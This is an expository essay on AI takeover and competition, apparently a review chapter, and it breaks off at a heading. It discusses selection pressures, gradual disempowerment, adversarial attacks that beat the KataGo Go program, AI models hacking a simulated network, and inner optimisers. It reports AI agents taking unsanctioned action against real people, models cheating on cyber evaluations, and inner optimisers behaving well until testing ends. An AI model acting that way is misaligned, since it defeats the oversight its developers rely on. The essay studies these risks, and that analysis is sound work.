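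Other agents might have an advantage for more ordinary reasons. Carlsmith mentioned agents that are willing to lie or steal, that have no frail humans to protect, or that never stop to ask whether their methods cause suffering. Learning how to give an AI the goals its designers intended wouldn't remove these advantages, because they come from the content of the goals.

When the audience pressed him, Carlsmith conceded that the locust example was slightly unfair, because it picks the most awkward opponent from all possible value systems. The example supports at most the tailored reading of the claim that optimisers win. Carlsmith also doubted that competitiveness has a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

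### Attack and defence

How much damage locusts could do depends largely on whether it is easier to take resources or to hold them. One person who responded to the talk thought it about 80% likely that defence has the advantage in space, because targets are far apart and hard to reach, and whoever arrives first can protect them with resources worth a small fraction of the targets' value. On this view, ignoring locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average.

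If an attacker needs ten units of resources to overcome one unit of defence, conquering an agent that spends a tenth of its holdings on defence uses up as much as it yields. A locust that attacked anyway would fall behind other locusts. In the growth model, the agents with goals could put about 9% of all resources into defence at year 200 and keep 84% for what they value. If one unit of attack could overcome ten units of defence, conquest would be profitable even against an agent that spent everything on defence.

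Carlsmith was struck by how confident people were about the tactics of wars that nobody has fought. The same respondent admitted that the most efficient structures in space might be easy to hit because they are too large to dodge, and gave a 40% chance that agents could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would destroy everything it reached. A locust might have no use for vacuum decay, since it would gain nothing to consume. But an agent that wanted destruction could use it to ruin opponents with far more resources, and making conquest unprofitable would not deter that agent.

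### Ending the competition

If some rivals have an advantage that can't be copied and won't agree to a truce, the remaining option is to stop them from arising or growing strong. A singleton could do this, because no rival can challenge it. In an essay on the future of human evolution, Bostrom had worried that minds with time for humour, love and play might lose out to minds that only worked. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he suggested that a singleton could prevent this by deliberately changing which traits helped members of the population to succeed. In the growth model, it could tax away the rivals' extra percentage point of growth each year, and the agents with goals would keep 99% for as long as the tax lasted.

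A singleton needn't be a dictatorship. Bostrom counted a democratic world republic, and even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else, provided that it could coordinate the whole society. But a world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. The definition doesn't specify whose goals prevail, so a paperclip maximiser could be a singleton too.

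The danger of a singleton is that everything depends on one institution. When a country adopts a ruinous economic policy, its neighbours can overtake it, take in its emigrants and give it an example to follow. A bad singleton has no neighbours to do this, although Bostrom thought a good one might keep a variety of societies within its borders for this reason. Carlsmith was uneasy about the same trade-off, because preventing locusts might involve limits on reproduction, technology or space settlement, and whoever enforced them could become tyrannical or stagnate. He nevertheless concluded that the best futures probably need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against value systems like the locust's.

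Advanced AI might make such an order last much longer than any human government. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman have argued that it would become feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any values, and build institutions of AI systems that would competently pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They call this lock-in. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors want different things. An AI system could avoid both problems by running exact copies of itself and consulting the original version to settle disputes about what its founders meant.

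Critics reply that a singleton only moves the competition inside itself. Its departments, copies and colonies still vary, and those better at gaining influence within it will tend to spread. If it suppresses all internal rivalry, it may decay until it can no longer rule. Colonists who leave at near light speed would also be very hard to govern, since an order sent after them might take centuries to arrive.

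These objections are strongest against a singleton that has to last forever. If it has a constant 0.1% chance of losing control each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 10,000. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be below one in a million. But it may only have to restrain locusts until other agents have claimed what they can defend. If that takes 200 years, it has an 82% chance of lasting long enough at the same 0.1% yearly risk.

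## Evolution, markets and other processes with no one in charge

Carlsmith's locusts spread because they want to, but a process can defeat the goals of everyone in it even if nobody wants that result. Suppose all the shopkeepers in a town close on Sundays and like having the day off. One of them starts opening on Sundays and takes customers from the others, who then open on Sundays too to win those customers back. Soon each shop has about as many customers as it started with, but the shopkeepers have all lost their day off.

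These shopkeepers respond to incentives, but the town would lose its day off even if they all kept their parents' hours without thinking about it. The few shops that had always opened on Sundays would earn more, the others would gradually go bankrupt, and people starting new shops would imitate the survivors. This process doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, which is a thesis about what agents have reason to do, because the shopkeepers never have to consider their reasons.

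### What selection requires

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied three conditions for natural selection to AI. They come from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- *Variation*: individuals differ in their traits.
- *Retention*, or inheritance: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- *Differential fitness*: some variants spread faster than others.

Evolution by selection requires variation, retention and differences in success, but not genes or goals. AI systems already meet all three conditions. Companies build many different systems and base new versions on old ones, and some systems attract more users than others. Retention doesn't require exact copying, because a developer who trains a model from scratch still reuses the designs and data that worked last time.

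The Price equation shows how much a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's trait, w is its number of offspring, and a bar means the population average. Δz is the average trait value of an individual's offspring minus the individual's own. The first term measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. The second measures any change in the trait between parent and offspring.

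Suppose half a population has some trait (z = 1) and averages 1.5 offspring, while the other half (z = 0) averages one. The overall average is 1.25 offspring and the covariance is 0.125, so the first term is 0.125/1.25 = 0.1. If offspring always match their parents, the second term is zero and the trait's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If instead one sixth of the trait-bearers' offspring lack the trait, the second term is 0.5 × 1.5 × (−1/6)/1.25 = −0.1, and the share stays at 0.5.

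Other processes can therefore offset selection. In this example, changing back a third of the trait-bearers' offspring in every generation would eventually eliminate the trait. If the trait made its bearers ten times as fit as the rest, 90% of their offspring would have to be changed back. The correction also has to be fast enough. Without it, the trait in the first example passes 99% after 12 generations, which takes 12 years if a generation lasts a year but only 12 days if it lasts a day.

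### Selfish behaviour without selfish motives

Hendrycks argued that selection will favour "selfish" AI systems, meaning those that behave in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense. The systems needn't intend this. If one kind of AI system is easy to switch off and another is so embedded in a company's daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance, more of the second kind will still be running after a few years, even if neither kind can foresee being switched off. Omohundro's chess machine, by contrast, would keep itself running because it had a motive to do so.

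Weak rules can spread in the same way. A system that breaks the law only when it won't get caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will sometimes earn its owner more. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between armies to reward such systems. He also expected people to check AI decisions less as months passed without a mistake, which would weaken the main restraint on selection.

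But what counts as fit depends on who is choosing, and at present people choose. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, Internet Explorer died out because it was slow and broke web pages, and Chrome spread because it worked better, so selection benefited users. Selection would harm people only if they chose badly or something else did the choosing. Both could happen. A system that only appears useful will spread as well as a useful one if customers can't tell the difference, and AI systems may increasingly design their own successors. The argument is much stronger for a period when AI systems do that than for a market in which customers can spot a bad product and switch.

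Hendrycks proposed several countermeasures, including better training objectives, constraints inside the systems, and regulation. In terms of the Price equation, a large enough fine reduces the fitness of systems that break the law, while retraining reverses the effects of selection in their offspring. He thought no single measure would be enough, but several imperfect ones might work together.

### When it doesn't matter who takes each step

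In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may even be easier than keeping one friend away from the restaurant.

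His main example for AI is the "production web". Companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and supply people with plenty of cheap goods. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to close. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

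Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of companies abandoning them. The ending stayed the same because, in each version, competition to produce removed whatever was slow. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised on the concept, said that the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, may explain such a failure better than the choices of particular firms. If so, making one company's AI safe wouldn't prevent the failure, and people would also need to reduce the competition.

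Critics replied that the story seems to rely on an unstated assumption that the AI is misaligned. An AI chief executive that served its shareholders would produce as much as its rivals, then use the proceeds as the shareholders wished. Competition forces a firm to produce, but that does not explain why the firm would come to value production more than its owners' lives. If food were running out, an executive that served its shareholders should work as hard to secure food as to build factories.

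Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. A board might tell its AI executive to stop asking for approval because the meetings slow the company down. The executive would be obeying the board, but it would make more decisions that the board disliked. Every board might prefer all companies to slow down, yet the boards might fail to agree to do so. Small errors could also compound. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners cared about, only 37% would be left.

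That calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors. The critics could also point out, as Shulman did about space probes, that an agent can compete now and spend resources on its goals later. Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring them might be a larger advantage early on. His story is more convincing as a warning about failed bargaining between companies than as a forecast, which also requires the efficient choice to win nearly every time. One reviewer of the post noted that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers can revolt.

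### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described a more detailed mechanism. They argued that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose the influence they had from being needed, and their deliberate steering becomes weaker too.

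A state, for example, needs workers to tax, soldiers who will obey orders, and officials to apply the law. Suppose workers provide 80% of a government's revenue. A strike that halves their earnings costs the government 40% of its revenue. If workers provide only 5%, because most of the money comes from taxes on AI companies, the same strike costs it 2.5%. The government then has much less reason to give way, even if the constitution hasn't changed.

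Culture depends on people in a similar way. A belief that destroys the communities holding it usually disappears along with them. If AI systems can also carry and spread beliefs, a belief could harm people far more without dying out. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as where the problem begins, because people get the values they use to govern everything else from their culture.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of lost human influence. In the milder one, people are richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. In the more severe one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Both could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working alone will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are efficient, even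 though their work fits human values less well, people could start to lose influence before any AI works independently.

An obvious defence is to use one system to protect people from another. For example, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, urges governments to pass such laws before they lose the incentive to do so. But Kulveit and colleagues warned that state payments would leave people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Both papers compare such a state to countries that live on oil money and can ignore their citizens. The comparison is useful but doesn't show that this result is inevitable. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive a change in the state's source of income.

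Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that the theory includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or their say in politics can organise, strike and change the law, and the expectation of powerful AI may provoke major conflict before the technology arrives. This is a fair criticism of any theory that predicts a smooth slide towards disaster. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but argued that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion against it. The disagreement is largely about timing. A strike works while an employer still needs the strikers, so resistance is much more likely to succeed if it comes early.

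*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates these scenarios as about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or from a few people seizing extreme power. It adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Other critics expect honest AI advisers to warn voters in time. A defender of the theory replied that an adviser might correctly recommend sweeping government reform but refuse to help with anything that could destabilise the government.

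People could depend on AI without losing control for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. At a workshop described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Liam Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that citizens' welfare can survive competition between states under certain conditions, such as when only two states are competing. Kulveit and colleagues identified a real source of human influence that AI could remove, but whether people would lose their remaining influence depends on how they responded.

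### Machinery that makes its own parts

Some writers think that nobody could hold selection back for ever. Their argument, which they call "substrate-needs convergence", concerns machinery that can maintain and replace itself without people. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Such machinery has countless effects on its surroundings.
2. Some of those effects happen to help its parts last longer or multiply.
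3. Parts with helpful effects become more common, whatever goals the machinery started with.
4. The machinery can measure, predict and correct only a tiny fraction of its effects, while selection acts on all of them.
5. Over time, it will therefore change the planet to suit machines, and people will be unable to live there.

Despite the name, this has little to do with instrumental convergence. The planet can change without any part wanting it to, just as a plant's shade can kill the grass beneath it without the plant wanting that.

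One critic answered that a culture can restrain a powerful species from using a weaker one as a resource, as in India, where most Hindus don't eat cows although they could. An AI civilisation might have a similar taboo, and individual machines might have an instinct against pollution. Defenders replied that 4,000 years is very short in evolutionary terms, and that cows need almost the same air, water and temperatures as people. They also argued that the restraint would have to be almost universal, because a few machines without it could keep multiplying.

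Another commenter offered an economic explanation that weakens the cow example. A family with too little grazing land can still keep a cow if the cow is free to wander over other people's land, so the taboo may last partly because it is useful. But the critic needed only to show that restraint is possible, because the defenders claimed that it must fail.

The fourth step doesn't establish that. A thermostat can't track the molecules in a room, but it can keep the room at 20°C. Similarly, machinery would need to control only those of its effects that matter to people, and strongly enough to offset selection. Defenders say that learning machines keep changing in ways that the original safeguards can't account for. That is a good reason to doubt that any fixed safeguard would last forever, but it doesn't rule out safeguards that also improve. Whether the correction could keep up would depend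 on the machines and their environment, and the argument gives no estimate of either.

### Can competition produce cooperation?

Beren Millidge, in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), pointed out that human values came out of fierce competition, which the arguments so far treat as a threat to whatever people value. People who help one another can defeat people who don't, so evolution would have favoured affection, and also anger at cheats. Competition also doesn't always leave a single winner. A great many kinds of plankton coexist while competing hard in much the same water. When one kind becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage.

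Cooperation needs the right conditions, however. Suppose two traders each gain 3 from an honest deal. If one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, each gets 1. In a single deal, each trader does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Now suppose they may meet again, and an honest trader who is cheated will cheat that partner in every later deal. If there is an 80% chance of another deal after each one, staying honest is worth 15 on average and cheating from the start is worth 9. If the chance is 20%, honesty is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25.

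Millidge's conditions for cooperation include repeated dealings and a memory for reputation. They also include roughly equal power, since a strong enough agent can take what it wants. He noted that an agent stronger than any one rival may still be weaker than all of them together. AI systems might cooperate even better than people, because they could remember every past deal and perhaps read one another's thoughts.

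Competition between groups can also favour cooperation, even when selfish individuals do better inside every group. *Moloch and multi-level selection* imagines a war between cooperative Athenians and selfish Spartans, which the Spartans lose because their generals can't agree on a plan. For a numerical example, suppose there are two tribes of 100 people. On average, each person has one child plus a number equal to the share of cooperators in their tribe, but cooperators have 0.2 fewer because they help others.

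| | Cooperators now | Cooperators in the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| First tribe | 80% | 78% |
| Second tribe | 20% | 17% |
| Both tribes together | 50% | 53% |

The share of cooperators falls in both tribes but rises overall, because the tribe with more of them grows faster. If each tribe started with 50 cooperators, the overall share would fall to 46%. The overall rise therefore depends on the groups having different shares of cooperators, and it won't last unless something maintains that difference. In the story, Athens spends the next thousand years at peace with itself and then falls to the much fiercer Macedonians.

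None of this guarantees people a place in the group. Hendrycks had argued that AI systems would have reason to return favours to people only while people had something to offer. AI-only groups might outcompete mixed ones because less capable human members would hold the mixed groups back. Commenters on the *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* made the same point, using people's treatment of other animals as an example. Millidge accepted that cooperation might not include humans and that competition doesn't always produce good values. He suggested making as many AI systems as possible at least roughly aligned, so that they could band together against any that weren't.

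Another commenter questioned whether cooperation of this kind would preserve what people care about in friendship. A friend cares about you for your own sake, whereas an ally who cooperates only for the benefits will betray you when the benefits stop. Habit would do little to prevent this, because a clever agent drops habits that no longer help, as children stop asking their parents for lifts once they can drive. One commenter compared such AI systems to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, but which nobody values for their own sake.

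Millidge was more hopeful because language models learn from human writing, which is full of ideas such as kindness and duty. That gives them an understanding of these values that evolution would otherwise have to produce again. Whether the models also care about these values depends on training, and caring would survive competition only if it helped the models spread or barely hindered them.

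## Exploiting weaknesses from outside and from within

An attacker can defeat an agent without outgrowing or outlasting it by finding one situation that the agent handles badly. According to the argument from exploitable weakness, every agent has such a weakness, so for any agent, some process could defeat it. Whether this is true depends partly on whether the agent can randomise its choices, for example by tossing a coin.

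### Doing the opposite

Suppose a program repeatedly guesses whether its opponent will write 0 or 1. It guesses the digit the opponent has written more often, or 0 if there is a tie. The opponent runs a copy of the program before each turn to see its guess, then writes the other digit. The program first guesses 0, so the opponent writes 1. The program then guesses 1, so the opponent writes 0. The opponent keeps alternating 1 and 0, and the program never guesses correctly, even though the pattern is easy to spot.

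The computer scientist Shane Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that this works against every predictor that is deterministic and computable. That means a predictor that always makes the same guess after the same digits, and whose guess a computer can always work out. If p(x) is the guess after the digits x, the opponent writes:

- x₁ = 1 − p(no digits)
- x₂ = 1 − p(x₁)
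- x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after a proof in which Georg Cantor changed each digit on the diagonal of a list of numbers. The opponent needs no goal. It consists of a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to do the opposite of what the copy predicts, so it is barely more complex than the predictor.

But the sequence defeats only that predictor. One that always predicts a change of digit would get the sequence above right from the second digit on. Legg also showed that for any computable sequence, some predictor gets every digit right. So although every predictor fails on some sequence, no single computable sequence defeats them all. This supports only the tailored reading of the claim, that different processes defeat different agents.

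An agent can protect itself from simple opponents by being complex. Legg measured the complexity of a sequence or predictor by the length of the shortest program that computes it. For any n, some predictor eventually learns every sequence that a program of up to n bits can produce, but that predictor must itself be at least about n bits long. An opponent that does the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts is always slightly too complex for it to learn. Legg's method for building the predictor also requires knowing how many programs of up to n bits produce digits forever, which no general method can calculate.

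In practice, the opponent needs an exact copy of the agent and has to know everything the agent has observed. It also has to finish running the copy before the agent moves. Legg allowed unlimited time, but if both sides have one second per digit and the agent uses all of it, the opponent needs a faster computer.

### Tossing a coin

The guessing game is a version of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the player who wants a match tosses the coin instead of choosing. If the opponent shows heads with probability q, then:

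P(match) = ½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

Whatever q is, no opponent can win more than half the time on average. Having an exact copy of the player doesn't help, because the copy's coin can land differently. Legg noted that an opponent can still stop any randomising predictor from guessing right much more than half the time, by writing whichever digit the predictor is less likely to guess. But if the predictor favours neither digit, the opponent can't push its success rate below a half, so even the tailored reading is false in this game.

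The coin has to be unpredictable to the opponent. Computers usually produce "random" numbers from a formula and a starting value, and anyone who knows both can work out every toss in advance.

In game theory, an agent's exploitability is the amount that the best possible opponent could gain from its mistakes. If two people play matching pennies for £1 a round and one of them shows heads 60% of the time, the best opponent wins 60% of the rounds and gains an average of 20p a round. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version that averages exploitability over the players. This average is zero exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, that happens only when both players randomise evenly.

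The coin-tosser breaks even on average, whoever it plays. Against somebody who always shows heads, an attentive player would soon win every round, while the coin-tosser would still win only half. Randomising also doesn't make an unfair contest fair. If the player wins £1 for a match and pays £2 otherwise, tossing a coin loses 50p a round on average, and no other strategy can guarantee a smaller loss.

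### Meeting an equal

The universal reading, on which one process could defeat every agent, is hard to defend if those agents include a copy of the process. Suppose the copy has the same resources and an equally good starting position. By symmetry, each has the same chance of beating the other. If only one can win, that chance is at most one half.

There are two ways round this. In some contests both sides can lose, as when two countries destroy each other with missiles, so each copy might defeat the other. Or the process might start first and, like a singleton, prevent any copy from acquiring equal resources. Its advantage would then come from its head start, since the copy is just as good at optimising.

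### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, players place stones to surround territory and capture their opponent's stones by enclosing them. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. It learned mainly by playing against itself, and in theory an idealised version of self-play leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for any real program to play perfectly, so KataGo was bound to have some weaknesses.

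In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. The new program played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. Its play was random at first, and it learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for the move it would choose in any position, but it couldn't inspect the network's inner workings.

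The researchers' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too soon, and further training produced an attacker that got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This attacker won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

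The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the attacker loses even to amateurs. An attacker therefore doesn't have to be more capable overall than the agent it defeats. This supports the argument from exploitable weakness, but it also counts against the claim that the stronger optimiser always wins, because KataGo was by far the stronger Go player. People might have a similar chance against a superhuman AI if they could practise on a frozen copy of it.

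### Trying to close the gap

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer was already using one of them, having added hand-made examples of the ring attack to its training. In another, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The win rates below aren't strictly comparable, because KataGo searched more in some tests than in others.

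| KataGo's defence | Attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 97% |
| Hand-made examples | Original ring attack | 0% |
| Hand-made examples | Same attacker after more training | 92% |
| Hand-made examples, late 2023 version | New attack in which KataGo gives away two stones | 91% |
| Hand-made examples, May 2024 version with heavy search | New ring attack | 56% |
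| Nine-round arms race | New ring attack | 81% |

The attacks took much less computing power than the defences. Retraining the original attacker took 8% as much as the defence, and the attacker in the last row took less than 5% as much as KataGo. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a different type of neural network, but ring attacks beat it too. They suspected that self-play was the cause, because a program that plays only against opponents like itself may never learn to handle unusual positions.

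In the arms race, KataGo and its attacker took turns training against each other, and whichever had trained last usually won. KataGo can't train during actual play, so it can lose the hundredth game in the same way as the first. A novice, by contrast, can learn to avoid the trap as soon as somebody explains it. An agent that notices a pattern in its losses, or refuses to play on, is harder to exploit than one that can't adapt.

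Results from other games suggest that training can reduce exploitability without removing it. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, trained opponents gained about 1 unit a round from an inexperienced agent but only about 0.25 from later versions of it. But in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained attackers eventually won more than half their games against agents from every training method tested. Ordinary matches also do not reliably show which agents are vulnerable. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes card-game agents that were closely matched against each other but whose results against a trained attacker differed by 28 points, although each defence was tested only once.

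Go programs apparently still have this problem. Ke Jie, a Chinese professional who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in 2026 that people can beat the best programs by pretending to be stupid. According to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026), he described playing chaotic moves and letting the program follow along until it gradually collapses. His remark is weaker evidence than a measured win rate, but it fits the earlier experiments.

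Beating KataGo by playing well is much harder. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it by two games to one in July 2026 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). But Shin began with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Someone who knows the trick, by contrast, can give the program nine stones and still win, according to Ke.

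### A network that doesn't fight back

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many of the best practices in cyber defence, to test whether AI systems can break into something closer to a real target. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

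According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no one had planted a way into the network, and the models had no human help. This is a rapid advance from April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore good evidence that these models can defeat fixed defences, but much weaker evidence that they can defeat an agent that responds to the attack.

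One reason is that a longer attack gives defenders more time to notice it. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of detecting and removing an intruder. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, and an attack of that length would go unnoticed about 11% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the figure would be about 45%. Both models always succeed on an unwatched network, but the faster one would be about four times as likely to get past this team. If the team had a 20% chance each hour, even the 15.4-hour attack would go unnoticed only 3% of the time.

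An attacker can try again, however, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost only $168. Twelve independent attempts with a 3% chance each would give the attacker about a 31% chance of at least one success. The attempts would not be independent if the defenders learned from each one, but the attacker might learn too. The defenders could also use the same model to look for weaknesses first. It would still be unclear whether attack or defence had the advantage, just as it is in a contest over resources. The test also gives no evidence about motive, because the models were doing what AISI asked them to do.

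### Optimisers inside optimisers

A takeover from within starts inside the system itself. Training a neural network is a search through a vast number of possible networks for one that scores well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned that this search might find a network that is itself an optimiser, with a different aim from the one its developers intended. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser, a type of inner optimiser.

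Suppose developers train a small network on a million mazes. It has no room to store a million routes. A general method that tries out paths internally and picks one that leads to the exit takes much less room and also works in mazes the network has never seen, so training may well favour it. Now suppose that every exit in training happens to be green. A network that looks for exits and a network that looks for green things will get the same score, so their scores give no basis for choosing between them. In a maze with a red exit and a green pond, the second network will plan a route to the pond, and better planning will get it there faster without correcting its goal.

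The developers lose out to the inner optimiser, which now uses their computers for an aim they didn't choose. Gradient descent doesn't lose, because it has no goal of its own.

Jessica Taylor, who proposed the obliqueness thesis, calls such processes "optimization daemons". She argues that they tend to appear when a designer splits a mind into separate parts for beliefs and values. If the belief part searches enough possible programs, it may find a better agent design than the designer's own. That agent, with its own values, could then outcompete the system around it. Taylor concludes that any workable way of separating beliefs from values will look very different from the obvious one. Her examples are mostly thought experiments about searches too large to run, so they show how a design could fail but not how often real training goes wrong.

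An inner optimiser's influence also depends on how well it performs. Suppose a system forecasts floods by averaging two programs, giving more weight to the one with the better record. One program always assigns a probability of 90% to what actually happens. The other does the same for years, then one day assigns it only 10%. If the two had equal weight until then, the combined forecast falls from 90% to 50% that day. But the second program's weight then drops from 50% to 10%, and another bad forecast would cut it to about 1%. The program can do serious harm only if one or two bad forecasts are enough, for example because engineers use the combined forecast to decide whether to open a dam.

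### Tumours and immune systems

Cancer shows that a takeover from within doesn't need a plan. Cells in a healthy body divide when they receive the right signals. If mutations let one cell divide without those signals, its descendants become more common, and so does any later mutation that helps them divide or spread. Thirty doublings turn one cell into about a billion. A tumour that kills its host usually dies too, though one dog cancer has survived for thousands of years by spreading between dogs during mating.

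Most bodies nevertheless keep their cells under control for decades. Damaged cells often repair or destroy themselves, and the immune system kills many of those that don't. Elephants have many more cells than people, which gives them many more chances for a cell to go wrong, but they don't seem to get more cancer. One likely reason is that they have about 20 copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from dividing, while people have one. These defences evolved because animals that died young of cancer left fewer offspring, so selection between animals held back selection among the cells inside them.

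Developers can build comparable defences by testing a model, monitoring what it does and retraining it, but their job is harder for two reasons. Animals evolved their defences over hundreds of millions of years, and a great many died in the process. Also, although some tumours escape the immune system, a tumour can't anticipate a test. An inner optimiser with enough foresight might behave well until the tests were over.

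### What training has produced so far

Trained networks can contain planning. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero, without the separate search that the program normally adds. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a simple probe of its internal activity identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Nobody had programmed the network to look ahead. Language models now often write out plans as they work, which shows without any probe that training can produce planners.

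Evidence for a separate aim is harder to interpret. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end. The program may have learned the wrong goal, but a simple habit of running to the right would produce the same behaviour without any inner search.

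More recent systems are capable enough for the difference to matter. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Such agents can plan, but these ones might have been pursuing their assigned task by forbidden means, which doesn't require a different final goal. Better evidence of an inner optimiser with its own aim would be a model that kept working towards the same unintended result in many unrelated tasks, and found another route whenever somebody blocked one.

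### Hitting the measure and missing the goal

An agent can also defeat itself by optimising a flawed measure of its own goal. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. Suppose a student wants to learn French and judges progress by test scores. An hour of real study adds one point, while an hour of practising exam tricks adds three points but teaches no French. With 100 hours, a student who maximises the score spends them all on exam tricks and gets 300 points. A less determined student who divides the time equally gets 200 points but learns some French.

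The same thing can mislead researchers. *UC-PSRO* (2026), which describes a method for training simulated swarms, first found that its swarms were about ten times harder to exploit than those trained with a rival method. But the reward was flawed, and both methods had produced swarms that avoided their mission. The advantage disappeared once the researchers corrected the reward and the swarms attempted the mission. Similarly, AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score in such a test may overstate a model's skill.

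Whether the agent itself has lost depends on its final goal. The student wanted to learn French, so 300 points is a failure. Omohundro's chess robot wants only a high number in its register of games won, so it loses nothing by changing the number directly, even if its owners are disappointed. A system that improved itself according to a flawed test of its own abilities could be in the student's position. Each round would make it better at raising its score, and it might spend more and more of its effort on that.

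## What experiments on AI systems show

If instrumental convergence is right, agents with many different goals should try to stay switched on and gain resources, and they should do so more often when it helps with their goal. Seeing an agent do this once isn't enough to confirm this. A model might resist shutdown because somebody told it to finish its work no matter what, because it learned from stories in which robots resist, or because it misunderstood the task. A good experiment therefore changes only whether the behaviour helps with the agent's goal. The experiments of 2026 come closer to this than the better-known ones of 2025.

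### Handing an agent a decision about itself

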